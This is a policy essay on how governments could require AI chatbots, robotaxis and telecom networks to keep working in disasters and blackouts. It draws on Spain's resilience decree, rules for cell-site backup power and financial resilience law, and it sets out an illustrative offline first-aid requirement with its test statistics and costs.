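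Neighbours can give physical help, which text cannot replace. By a widely cited estimate, about 35,000 people were trapped after the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, and neighbours and relatives freed some 27,000 of them. Many American towns run courses of about 20 hours that train volunteers in first aid, light rescue and putting out small fires. A trained neighbour can look at a wound, notice that a patient is getting worse and say when she is unsure. But there may be only one on the street, and a large earthquake would injure more people than she could treat.

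The model is most useful to a person alone with an unusual question, such as how to adjust a drug schedule after missing two doses or what a label in a foreign language means. It is available at any hour, and it can explain the radio's instructions to someone who doesn't speak the language. But a wrong answer to the drug question could do great harm, so the model's answer should state what is uncertain and direct the person to the leaflet or a pharmacist.

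Having more than one fallback costs little. A battery radio is cheap, a printed plan costs almost nothing, and a model that came with the phone adds no cost. A household could test all of them in one evening by switching off the phones' connections and trying to find the nearest shelter, the local radio frequency and the instructions for each person's medicines.

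## What rules could require of AI services, and what they would cost

Governments already make some companies prepare for blackouts and supplier failures. Phone companies in several places must have backup power at their cell sites, and European banks have to plan for losing a cloud provider. The main AI laws place almost no such duties on chatbot providers, so anyone drafting such rules would have to borrow from the older ones.

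### Backup power and roaming

Spain's government drafted a decree on network resilience after the floods of October 2024 and the blackout of April 2025. It would require operators to maintain mobile coverage for four hours after the grid fails, for 50% of the population in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil*, 2026). Control centres whose failure could affect the whole country would need backup power for 24 hours, and regional ones for 12. By late October the EU had cleared the text and the government was finalising its approval (El Español, *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras*, 2026).

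Four hours of battery power would cover many local power cuts but not a repeat of the 2025 blackout. Batteries that lasted exactly four hours would have run out at about 4:30 pm that day, while the loss of signal in Spain was worst between 9 and 10 pm. The decree would mainly have helped people served by small city sites, which began to fail within half an hour.

The ministry's target is also for coverage, not data speed. Spain's competition regulator says the draft provides for giving priority to some kinds of traffic in a crisis (CNMC, 2026). If calls and texts come first, a phone could show a signal and still fail to load a chatbot's answer.

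California's rule is stricter but covers a smaller area. In 2020, after wildfires and deliberate power cuts, the state's utilities commission ordered mobile companies to have 72 hours of backup power in districts with high fire risk. The companies must maintain a minimum level of service, including emergency calls, official alerts and basic web browsing for emergency information. Such a connection could probably also carry typed questions to a chatbot.

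Norway requires about two hours of backup power at cell sites in larger towns and four hours elsewhere. The state also pays for three days of backup at selected sites in vulnerable municipalities, so that residents have somewhere to go for a signal during a long power cut.

The United States has no general federal rule requiring backup batteries at cell sites. After Hurricane Katrina, the Federal Communications Commission tried to require eight hours of backup power at these sites, but phone companies challenged the rule in court and the White House budget office rejected it in 2008. Since 2024 the commission has instead required mobile companies to arrange roaming on one another's networks for disasters, and to test that the roaming works.

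CNMC suggests roaming as a cheaper option than batteries in some areas, and satellite links as a later option. If four companies have masts in the same village, roaming lets one company's batteries serve everyone. But the company that pays for the batteries must also carry its rivals' customers, so each company has a reason to wait for another to invest. A roaming rule therefore works best alongside a battery rule, or with payment to the company whose masts keep working.

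### Banks and their suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring companies to plan for the loss of a computer service. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) separates rules about whether an AI system is trustworthy from rules about whether a service keeps running when the system fails. A bank can have an accurate, fair and well-documented model and still be unable to use it if the model's only supplier goes down.

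British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption they can accept. Firms must show that they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed similar duties since January 2025. The act applies to AI that supports a financial service as it does to any other technology, so a bank that uses AI to approve payments has to plan for the AI to fail. Shelby suspects that many firms have not planned for AI failures, because the staff who check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share records with those who plan for outages.

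Regulators can also supervise some suppliers directly. The EU published its first list of critical technology suppliers in November 2025. The 19 companies on it included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. In Britain, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system's stability or public confidence in it. In July 2026, Shelby cited commentary predicting that major AI and cloud companies would be designated.

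A tolerance measured only in hours of downtime can miss an AI failure. Shelby describes a model that scores loan applications while the bank moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time but gets steadily less accurate for the new group. The bank records no breach because the service never went down. A rule for disaster advice would have the same gap if it required a chatbot to answer but set no limit on wrong answers.

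### Driverless cars in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can use public roads, and the utilities commission regulates robotaxi passenger service. The commission requires each company to have a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how riders can contact staff during a trip.

Waymo needed the California Public Utilities Commission to approve a new plan before it could expand its service in 2026. The commission's staff asked how Waymo would protect riders during operational disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, the steps it would take to limit a disruption, and its messages to riders. Staff judged the reply responsive and the plan complete, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They checked the plan against the commission's list of required contents,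 and that check is much easier to pass than a test of what the fleet would do in a blackout.

San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped Waymo cars could block its buses and trams, as they had in San Francisco. The commission's staff found the objection outside the scope of their review, writing that the DMV handles safe operation on the roads and that broader policy belongs in an open proceeding, Rulemaking 25-08-013. This division of work is reasonable, but it meant Waymo received approval before anyone had answered the objection.

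A separate state law, in force since July 2026, gives a robotaxi company two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area after emergency officials tell it to keep out. This law is easier to test because an inspector can time the company's response. But the company's instruction still has to reach the cars, so the law would help less if an earthquake had taken down the mobile network.

### What AI laws require

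The EU's AI Act comes closest to a continuity duty in its rules for high-risk systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to do this. They include AI that sorts emergency calls or dispatches ambulances, so the duty could matter greatly in a disaster. But it sets no continuity requirement in hours and doesn't cover ordinary chatbots. Shelby notes that a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027.

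Companies with the most powerful general models must also report serious incidents to the EU. These include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the code of practice that many of the companies have signed sets a two-day deadline for the first report. A four-hour ChatGPT outage would probably not qualify, because it is reversible and a chatbot is not legally critical infrastructure.

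The best-known American state laws are similar. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the largest models to report certain safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. Neither law requires them to report an outage alone.

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, places firmer duties on cloud companies, data centres and DNS providers, which must plan for backups and disaster recovery. A chatbot company benefits when its suppliers follow these rules, but their plans don't cover a fault in its own login system.

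Some respondents to Spain's public consultation asked the government to extend its draft decree to cloud and AI platforms and require them to plan their recovery and report serious failures (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto*, 2025). When the digital ministry described the decree in June 2026, it listed data centres, undersea cables, satellites and internet exchanges, but not AI platforms.

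### The parts of a testable requirement

To be testable, a rule for AI services in emergencies has to state the function it protects, the condition that triggers it, how long the function must last, the minimum quality, the population covered, how compliance will be tested, and what the company must disclose. A rule that said only "AI services must be resilient in emergencies" would be nearly useless, because a company couldn't tell what to build or prove that it had complied.

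Spain's planned decree already has several of these parts. It would require mobile coverage to continue for four hours after the grid fails, eventually for 75% of the population. Under the 2025 draft, government inspectors could take their own measurements on an operator's network. The largest gap is the lack of a minimum quality standard, since coverage alone doesn't ensure that a message gets through.

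A good fallback can be useless if its trigger is badly chosen. During the Rogers outage in Canada, phones that still had a signal did not switch to a rival network, even though Rogers's own network was not working. A rule can also be ineffective if it defines the population badly. A company could meet a requirement to reach 95% of a country's people while failing everyone in a region that holds the other 5%.

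### An illustration: 72 hours without a network

The following requirement is an invented example for a large chatbot provider. It covers first-aid and evacuation guidance for people whose phones can't reach the service for three days.

| Part | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Function | First-aid answers based on checked text, a stored map and the official evacuation plan for the user's district |
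| Trigger | No answer from the server within 15 seconds, even if the phone shows a signal |
| Duration | 72 hours after the last connection, with 60 answers using no more than a quarter of a full battery |
| Minimum quality | At most four dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, and no statement that a road or shelter is open without a dated official notice |
| Population | At least 80% of users in every region, including people with cheap phones |
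| Test | Once a year on 1,000 phones per region, half in airplane mode and half with a signal but no route to the provider |
| Disclosure | Published results by region, language and price of phone |

The battery limit is realistic. Even the 177-billion-parameter model that Krause ran on an iPhone would have used about 21% of a charge to generate 60 answers of 300 tokens each.

The limit on dangerous answers is harder to set, because a good model can fail a short test by bad luck. To be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, the regulator could ask 300 questions and allow no dangerous answers. But a model that answers one in 500 questions dangerously, which is well within the target, would pass this test only 55% of the time. With 1,000 questions and up to four dangerous answers allowed, the same model would pass about 95% of the time, while a model that answers 1% of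 questions dangerously would pass only about 3% of the time. The longer test costs more because clinicians have to mark more answers.

The small first-aid model that Salvi and colleagues tested would almost certainly fail, since all four judges flagged four of its 41 answers as dangerous. A provider would probably have to show checked pages for most questions and use a model only to find the right page. Checked pages also fit on cheap phones that can't run a model, which makes the 80% target achievable.

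If 80% of 1,000 phones tested in a region have a working fallback, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. But the owners would have to agree to take part, and people who volunteer may keep their apps more up to date than others do, so the true share for the region could be lower.

The evacuation guidance would include only the district's planned routes and meeting points, with the date of the plan, unless the phone received an official alert by cell broadcast.

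### Who should bear the duty

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should divide responsibility according to how much each party contributes to a risk, knows about it and can prevent it. A developer knows how its model tends to fail but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know the model's weaknesses. The research, which Microsoft funded, is mainly about AI that takes unexpected actions, but the principle also applies to outages.

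| Who | What they control | What they don't control |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Spare servers, priority for urgent questions, offline functions | Power at cell sites |
| Organisation using the AI | Its staff, phone lines, paper records and choice of backup | Faults at its supplier's own suppliers |
| Network operator | Batteries, roaming and traffic priority | The chatbot's answers |
| State | Official alerts, checked guidance and public money | The provider's software |

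A duty on the AI provider alone would have done little for the woman with the insulin question, because her cell site had failed while the provider was still working. The network operator has to deal with that failure, but phone companies often rent mast space from tower companies, which then have a say in how many batteries fit there. Spain's decree will let operators share the cost of the reinforcement with tower companies, El Español reports.

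When a clinic replaces its receptionists with a chatbot, the clinic should have the main duty to make sure patients' calls are answered, because it knows which calls are urgent and chose to replace them. Reed and colleagues likewise want the organisation that uses an AI system to remain mainly responsible. But the chatbot's provider should have a duty to disclose its own suppliers, so that the clinic can choose a backup that doesn't rely on the same ones.

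For people who use a chatbot directly, rather than through a clinic or bank, the provider should build the offline function and the state should supply the guidance. If a health ministry writes and checks the first-aid pages once, every provider can use them, and people are less likely to get contradictory advice. A mistake in the shared pages would reach everyone, which is a reason to spend heavily on checking them.

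Insurers could enforce some duties without a new law. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers take account of audited safety standards and, where suitable, require "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system to see whether it copes. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They also advise insurers to exclude losses from a failed model supplier, which would give a business a reason to keep a backup, because it would have to pay for the outage itself. This pressure works only where someone has bought insurance, and a person asking a free chatbot an urgent question has no policy.

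### Cost and competition

Spain's ministry estimated that the 2025 version of the decree would cost companies €51 million to €73 million, or about €1 to €1.50 per resident. The estimate predates the June 2026 targets, so the final cost may be quite different. Most operators opposed a general duty to provide backup power, citing technical, financial and logistical limits, particularly at rural sites. Other respondents supported stronger backup at critical sites if public money helped pay for it.

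On its own, the draft's maximum fine of €2 million per infringement gives a large operator little reason to comply. If one operator's share of those costs were €15 million, paying a single fine would be much cheaper than buying the batteries. The government could, however, fine the operator again and take interim measures.

The cost to an AI service would depend heavily on what the rules required. Publishing a list of suppliers is cheap. Reserving spare processors for a surge could be very expensive, since they would stand idle or do work that the provider could interrupt. An offline guide is somewhere in between. As a hypothetical example, if building and testing one cost €5 million a year, a provider with 20 million users in the country would pay 25 cents per user, while one with 200,000 would pay €25.

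A safety rule can entrench large companies. If a small provider leaves the market because it can't spread the cost of complying, more people depend on the few that remain, and the rule would then make correlated failure worse. Spain's decree limits this danger by applying mainly to companies with more than half a million users or €50 million in revenue, and to those with critical or emergency roles. CNMC asked the government to review the thresholds and warned that the proposed security plans could duplicate companies' existing duties.

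The state could reduce small providers' fixed costs by supplying checked pages and test questions. Some duties could also help small providers compete. If hospitals had to keep a backup that didn't share their main provider's suppliers, a small independent company could sell them one when a larger rival that used the main provider's cloud could not.

### False reassurance

An official label such as "works in emergencies" might persuade people to throw out their radios and paper maps. In an invented example, 70% of households have another source of guidance before the rule, and 30% have none. After the rule, the offline guide works for 80% of households, but only 50% keep another source. If the guide is equally likely to work whether or not a household has another source, 10% now have no guidance, down from 30%. If the guide worked for only 40% of households, 30% would have no guidance, the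 same as before the rule.

The result could be worse if the households without a working guide are also the ones without a radio, as may happen among people with little money. In the first case, up to 20% of households could then have neither. A guide that gave dangerous advice could also leave people worse off than no guide would.

This danger is a good reason to publish failures as well as passes, and to make the label specific. A label such as "Gives first-aid advice without a signal, but cannot tell you which roads are open" is less reassuring than a green tick but much more useful. The annual test could also include a message reminding owners to keep a radio and a printed list of medicines.

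### Batteries or AI fallbacks?

Better batteries at cell sites help with almost everything people need from a phone in a blackout, including emergency calls, family messages, official alerts, maps and chatbots. In the invented blackout example, keeping more cell sites running improved the woman's chance of an answer far more than a perfectly reliable provider would have. MEO's results in Portugal show what an operator can achieve. A government with one budget for all of this should probably start with the batteries.

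Four-hour batteries run out, though, while an offline guide keeps working as long as the phone has charge. Extending every cell site from four hours to 72 would take about 18 times as much stored energy, or a generator and someone to refuel it. Norway avoids that cost by giving three days of power to selected sites only. People far from those sites would still need an offline guide on their phones or on paper. Batteries also can't help when the AI company itself has failed.

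The two measures compete directly for the same money only if the state pays for both. Otherwise, a duty on a phone company raises phone bills or reduces that company's profits, and a duty on an AI company raises subscription prices or reduces the AI company's profits.

### Is AI essential enough to regulate?

Nobody has shown that people need chatbots in a disaster, and the outages studied so far mostly caused delay and inconvenience. Forcing companies to hold large reserves for an unproven need could waste a lot of money, which is a strong argument against imposing expensive duties on chatbot providers today.

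That argument is weaker against duties that cost little or that would produce the missing evidence. After a declared disaster, a large provider could publish how many requests it received from the affected area each hour, compared with a normal day, and how many concerned health, travel or shelter. Totals for a whole region would reveal little about individuals. Researchers could compare them with the share of phones that had lost their signal, to distinguish people who could have asked but didn't from those who had no connection.

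Waiting for complete evidence is also risky, because people can come to depend more on the service while it works well. A clinic that closes its phone line this year can't reopen it during a flood next year. A reasonable compromise is to impose the expensive duties only once people depend on the service enough that losing it would leave them much worse off.

### Thresholds of dependence

Spain's threshold of half a million users is easy to check, but it measures size rather than dependence. It would capture a chatbot that ten million people use for entertainment but not an AI tool that sorts calls at one emergency centre. The decree partly solves this by covering companies that provide emergency services, whatever their size. Shelby proposes classifying a firm's AI tools by how critical the service is and how easily the firm could replace the tool, which comes closer to measuring dependence.

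An organisation can measure its dependence on AI by switching it off for an hour, as in the call-centre example. A regulator could require a tested fallback from any essential service that leaves more than, say, 5% of its urgent tasks unfinished during such a drill. A company could avoid this requirement by keeping enough trained staff, which would be a good outcome. If the threshold were based on size, a company could avoid it only by staying small or splitting up.

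For robotaxis, the experts Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings both want extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman wants companies to prove that they could handle an earthquake, and Cummings wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A fixed number of cars would be simple, but the danger depends on how many cars each remote agent has to help. A permit could instead set the limit with the formula for a fleet waiting on remote assistance:

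Largest fleet = C / q(stress)

C is the number of questions the remote team can answer per hour, and q(stress) is the number each car sends per hour in a simulated blackout. A team that can answer 1,200 questions an hour could support 480 cars if each sends 2.5 an hour, or 1,200 cars if better software cuts that rate to one. The regulator would need to set the limit on cars somewhat lower, because questions arrive in bursts.

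The company could then hire agents, improve its software or run fewer cars. It would have to show the regulator figures that Waymo has declined to disclose. The simulation would have to include a lost connection as well as dark traffic lights.
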